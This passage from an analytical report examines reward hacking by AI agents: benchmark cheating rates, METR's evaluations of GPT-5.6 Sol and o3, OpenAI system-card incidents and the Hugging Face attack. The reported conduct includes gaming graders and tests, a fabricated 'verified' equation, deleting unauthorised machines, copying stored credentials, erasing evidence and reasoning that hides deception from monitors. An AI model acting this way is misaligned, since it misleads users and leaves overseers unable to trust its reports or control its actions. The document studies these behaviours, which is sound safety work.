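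Every honest attempt fails on ImpossibleBench, so the explanation correctly predicts that greater ability won't keep a model from cheating. The higher cheating rates of more capable models could come from greater skill at finding and carrying out tricks. The explanation doesn't predict the lower rates of the newer Claude models, or the difference between GPT-5's 76% on the one-off SWE-bench tasks and its 2.9% on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Both sets are impossible to solve honestly, so an agent may decline to cheat even when it has no honest solution.

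In Roth and colleagues' ranking of twelve models across 21 games, models that won more often without loopholes did not generally use them less. This is the clearest case against the explanation that honest ability reduces the need for loopholes. The correlation between how often each model used a loophole and how often it won games in which it hadn't used one is slightly positive, at about 0.3, and close to zero without Gemma 4 31B, which had the lowest win rate. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none, yet their win rates without loopholes in those games were similar, at 66% and 60%.

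So difficulty affects how often a given model uses loopholes, but differences between models depend heavily on each model's tendency to use them. Developers can change this tendency through training, including the reasoning training discussed earlier, and users can change it through instructions. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade exploits, all five models in that experiment used them less, though the rates did not fall to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models used loopholes slightly less when threatened.

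These findings don't establish how often stronger agents use loopholes when people give them harder work. Gabor and colleagues warn that exploitation may only have moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set. Researchers could help answer the question by giving abler models longer tasks so that all models have similar success rates, as Rakhsha and colleagues did in LUMINA. If the abler models still used loopholes less often, easier work could not be the reason.

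### Ability and parameter count

All four benchmarks measure ability by test scores. Zhong and colleagues use scores on the original programming tasks, Gabor and colleagues use the share of problems solved, and Roth and colleagues use the win rate without loopholes. The abstract of *SpecBench* states that smaller models have larger gaps, but the supporting analysis ranks models by MMLU score, not parameter count. Li found that the two are related among open models, but the models in *SpecBench* also differ in developer, training and harness, and any of these differences could have produced the trend.

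The closest thing to a size comparison is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in the ranking of twelve models. Averaged over the four kinds of loophole, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 8.5% and the mini version 10.0%. The direction depends on the loophole:

| Loophole | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 0% | 0% |
| Bug in the game | 28% | 40% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 2.9% | 0% |
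| Inserting text for the opponent | 2.9% | 0% |

The bug figures come from five runs of each of five games, so the comparison is between 7 runs out of 25 and 10 out of 25. That difference is too small to show an effect of model size. The two models may also have been trained differently, and OpenAI hasn't published the parameter count of either.

### Grading the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of behaviour that might make AI systems hard to control, including reward hacking. Three reviewers rated each study on three kinds of validity: construct validity (whether it measures what it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all the important aspects) and external validity (whether its results would carry over to other settings, including ordinary use). The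 possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient".

A study with any insufficient rating counts as speculative evidence. Positive findings make the behaviour "weakly plausible" if most of the study's ratings are cautionary, and "highly plausible" if most are reasonable. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the behaviour will occur.

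In one of the two reward-hacking studies in the review, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the chance to cheat at chess. Roth and colleagues write that the agent had access to the game's full code and that a language model evaluated what it did. They rated the study's construct validity as reasonable but were cautious about the other two kinds of validity, citing questionable prompting, an imprecise definition and little variety in the prompts. They judged the study's evidence "weakly plausible".

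The other study, by Denison and colleagues (2024), trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. This happened in less than 1% of attempts but persisted after retraining. The reviewers were cautious on all three counts, partly because the training was so artificial, and again judged the evidence "weakly plausible".

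These grades aren't unusually low. None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity, and METR's original paper on time horizons, which the review treats as evidence about agency, received cautionary ratings on all three counts. The review stopped selecting studies in August 2025, before any of the four benchmarks came out.

By the same standards, *SpecBench* has the weakest construct validity of the four, because its gap doesn't distinguish exploits from poor programming. ImpossibleBench and Hack-Verifiable Environments define a violation in advance and detect it automatically, but neither can always show why the agent committed it. An agent may correct a faulty test in good faith, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Content validity is also limited, since three of the benchmarks cover only programming and the fourth covers only games.

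External validity is the hardest to establish because the benchmarks include loopholes by design. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show how often an agent would encounter a usable loophole in ordinary work. GPT-5's cheating rate of 76%, for instance, comes from tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would cheat on a typical programming job.

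## Unintended solutions reported from real use and developers' tests

Outside such benchmarks, agents have found unintended loopholes, both in tests of their abilities and in ordinary work at AI companies.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. While trying to measure the model's time horizon, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

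The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The rule for counting cheats can greatly change the estimated time horizon. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on the other four. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%, so the 50% horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. Counting them as successes gives 70%, so the horizon must be longer. Discarding them leaves three successes in six attempts, which puts the horizon at about 20 hours.

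Each rule is a guess about what the agent would have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure is too harsh if the agent could have done the task honestly, as o3 could when it copied the answers to Thaman's log task. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it never did. Discarding it assumes that the agent's other attempts are a fair sample. For Sol, discarding cheats left no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

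METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even the usual rule depends on detecting cheating, because any cheat METR misses counts as a success. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. If Sol could have done some of the tasks without cheating, this comparison understates its ability. Cheating therefore makes it harder to tell whether newer models are better at long tasks.

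Sol's high rate of cheating may partly reflect the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

### How often o3 cheated

A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described similar behaviour by OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, disabled a function the grader needed to measure the running time, and returned that answer.

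METR found cheating in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs on HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's original tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the seven research-engineering problems of RE-Bench, which implies a rate of around 30%. On one of those problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, which made scoring easier to bypass and may have drawn o3's attention to the possibility of bypassing it. The RE-Bench problems were also harder, and the harness was different. A single cheating rate for o3 would therefore mean little without a description of the tasks.

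The rates also depend on how METR searched for cheating. On RE-Bench, staff inspected unusually high scores, then read every run of the tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two screening methods on runs by an earlier Claude model. Together, the methods found five cases of cheating, but only two were found by both. METR warned that its figures might be significantly too low.

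Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of o3's behaviour. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one task, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. In another version of the prompt, METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

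People attempting METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, and a few used them.

These results aren't comparable enough to show a trend. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions "many cases" of cheating by GPT-5, and the evaluation of Sol ranks it above earlier models for cheating but doesn't give its rate. METR had also changed its task suite since testing o3.

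### Successive models on the same test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The company cut recorded conversations and coding sessions off partway and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one from that point. Another model then labelled any misaligned behaviour, meaning anything that went against what the user wanted. Because both models continued the same sessions, a difference between them can't come from users giving the newer model harder work.

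Coding agents also need tools that respond to their actions, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using a copy of the code from the time of the original session. To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI gave Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

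| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-5.5 | Limit on comparison with earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting whether work was complete in ChatGPT | About 30% less often | OpenAI had changed the simulation |
| Concealing uncertainty in ChatGPT | 10% less often | OpenAI had changed the simulation |
| Serious misaligned actions in internal coding | More often | OpenAI had changed the severity levels |
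| Avoiding overwriting a user's changes | Slightly worse | Earlier models had extra cautionary instructions |
| Completing the task without overwriting changes | Equal | Earlier models had extra cautionary instructions |

The results for ChatGPT and internal coding point in opposite directions, so whether the newer model behaved better depends on the setting. "Serious" here means severity level 3 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI never observed Sol taking a level 4 action, which must be part of a broader misaligned plan.

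OpenAI describes the absolute rate of serious actions as low but discusses only the relative change. A 2026 blog post, *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial*, gives the rate as about 0.25% of tasks, but this figure is second-hand and OpenAI's discussion of the results doesn't confirm it.

Three of OpenAI's examples show how varied these actions are:

- A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran the clean-up on those. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.
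- Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. In fact, the script had simply been given the known answer.
- A job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised this.

The research draft is the clearest unintended solution because it contained the expected result without the calculation that was supposed to produce it. Restarting the job with borrowed credentials achieved the user's goal by a forbidden method. Deleting the wrong machines is better described as overreach, because it did nothing the user wanted. An overall rate of misaligned actions therefore includes overreach as well as unintended solutions.

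OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest thinking-time settings is part of the cause, and found that instructions emphasising persistence could make the effects stronger. This directly but tentatively supports a link between long tasks and unintended solutions. An agent that keeps trying after an obstacle will complete more long tasks, but it will also have more chances to try something the user would have refused.

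Sol belongs to a family with two smaller models, Terra and Luna. According to the system card, OpenAI's larger models were generally better than the smaller ones at finishing complex tasks while leaving the user's changes alone. Greater size may therefore reduce this kind of damage, but OpenAI doesn't give the models' parameter counts, and their training may also differ.

Anthropic has measured how often its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models exploit loopholes in realistic coding environments. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the company published few details and did not release the tests, so outsiders can't run later models on them. Public benchmarks can partly fill this gap. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on one, CheatBench, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

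### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their task and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early account that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR later reached a different conclusion. Platformer quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who writes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, the program that graded them, to help them undermine it.

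The agents seem to have expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. According to Cotra, they started several ambitious research projects to tamper with the scorer or fool it. These efforts were pointless because the scorer did not check the records of their work. If METR is right about the motive, hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

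Planning over many steps made this possible. Many of the shortcuts described earlier take only a few actions, such as opening a file and copying its contents. These agents instead pursued a series of subgoals, which were to get information about the scorer, use it to find a weakness, and exploit that weakness to have their results accepted. The early steps earned no credit by themselves. An agent that lost track of its aim after a few dozen actions might have had the same idea but probably would not have gotten far with it.

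But planning ability doesn't explain why the agents tried to fool the scorer. It also didn't lead them to check whether the obstacle they were working around existed, or to ask a person. Platformer reports that METR's automated search found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering alerting humans to the hacking. The incident therefore fits the idea that better planning makes more elaborate unintended solutions possible, while training and situation affect whether an agent pursues them. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, so the incident can't show what parameter count contributed.

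Anthropic's agents have also gone beyond the limits of their tests. The Decoder, citing METR, mentions incidents Anthropic reported in which agents escaped closed test environments to cheat on tasks. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a Claude agent that used social engineering (manipulating people) during a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

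### Rates, cases and severity

Reports of such incidents became more common during 2026, but that alone doesn't show that agents were misbehaving more often. The number of reports also depends on how much people use agents and how many cases they notice and publish.

In the following invented example, the rate per task halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold:

| | First year | Second year |
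|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Unintended solutions per task | 1 in 400 | 1 in 800 |
| Cases | 100 | 500 |
| Share of cases made public | 5% | 20% |
| Public reports | 5 | 100 |

Cases grow fivefold because agents attempt ten times as many tasks but produce unintended solutions at half the rate per task (10 × ½ = 5). Reports grow twentyfold because a larger share of cases also becomes public. Someone who counted only the reports would conclude that agents had become much worse, although the rate per task had halved.

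An agent is more likely to take an unacceptable shortcut at some point in a longer task, even if its behaviour at each step does not change. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking one at each step would do so at least once in about 0.5% of 50-step tasks and about 9.5% of 1,000-step tasks. Developers could make their per-task rates easier to interpret by also reporting the rate per action or per hour of work.

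The Decoder reports that METR's study of agents used inside AI companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participating companies. The incident count can't be turned into a rate without the total number of tasks. If the agents had done 10,000 tasks, the rate would be 0.44%, but if they had done 10 million, it would be 0.00044%. The total would also have to cover the same agents and period as the incidents, and the companies would have to have searched all of that work with equal care.

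Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes a case from METR's study in which an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. Erasing evidence is more serious than inflating a test score because it makes the work harder to check. But METR concluded that agents of that period couldn't have hidden a large unauthorised operation if the company had actively investigated.

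In 2025, METR called the cheating it observed relatively benign because it was easy to notice and usually produced programs that failed in obvious ways. The Hugging Face attack, however, affected another company's systems. IST places the attack and two other incidents, including the Claude agent's social engineering, at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. A count of incidents would give the attack the same weight as a single fabricated result, even though hundreds of agents took part.

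The severity of an unintended solution also depends on what the agent can access. The same unauthorised clean-up could delete a temporary file in a closed test environment or a company's records in ordinary use. As people trust agents with more accounts and longer jobs, the average harm per case could rise even while the rate of cases falls. Stricter permissions and backups could reduce that harm, so comparing harm between two models also requires accounting for the safeguards around each one.

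### What companies disclose

Most of this information comes from the companies that built the models, or from evaluators who depend on those companies for access. Tech Policy Press points out that leading developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither.

Developers also set conditions on evaluators' reports. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, as described earlier. It said it wanted to protect confidential information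 that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible commercial reason.

Selection bias can also exaggerate the problem. Uuk and colleagues warn that influential studies probably over-represent striking positive findings, because null results attract less attention. News reports probably have the same bias, since reporters have little reason to cover an agent that repairs software for a week without incident.

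METR considered Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could detect more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. In its 2025 report, METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating rewards cheating that the monitor can't see, and suggested fixing the loophole instead.

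OpenAI often assesses misalignment by having one model read another's written reasoning, but its own tests show that this can miss a change in behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, a monitor that could see only the reasoning detected fewer of Sol's deceptive answers than of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, whereas Sol's reasoning seemed more honest than its final reply. Monitors that can also see the agent's actions and replies do better.

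Sol was also slightly better at changing its written reasoning on request, succeeding in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are very low, and following an instruction about reasoning is different from hiding a plan. But if this ability keeps growing, monitors that rely on written reasoning could undercount misbehaviour by the most capable models.

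METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data to find out why an agent misbehaved. The researchers could then repeat the incident with different safeguards, test whether the agent would have gone further, and look for training tasks that had rewarded similar behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes examining whether training has suppressed evidence of worse behaviour without removing the cause of that behaviour.
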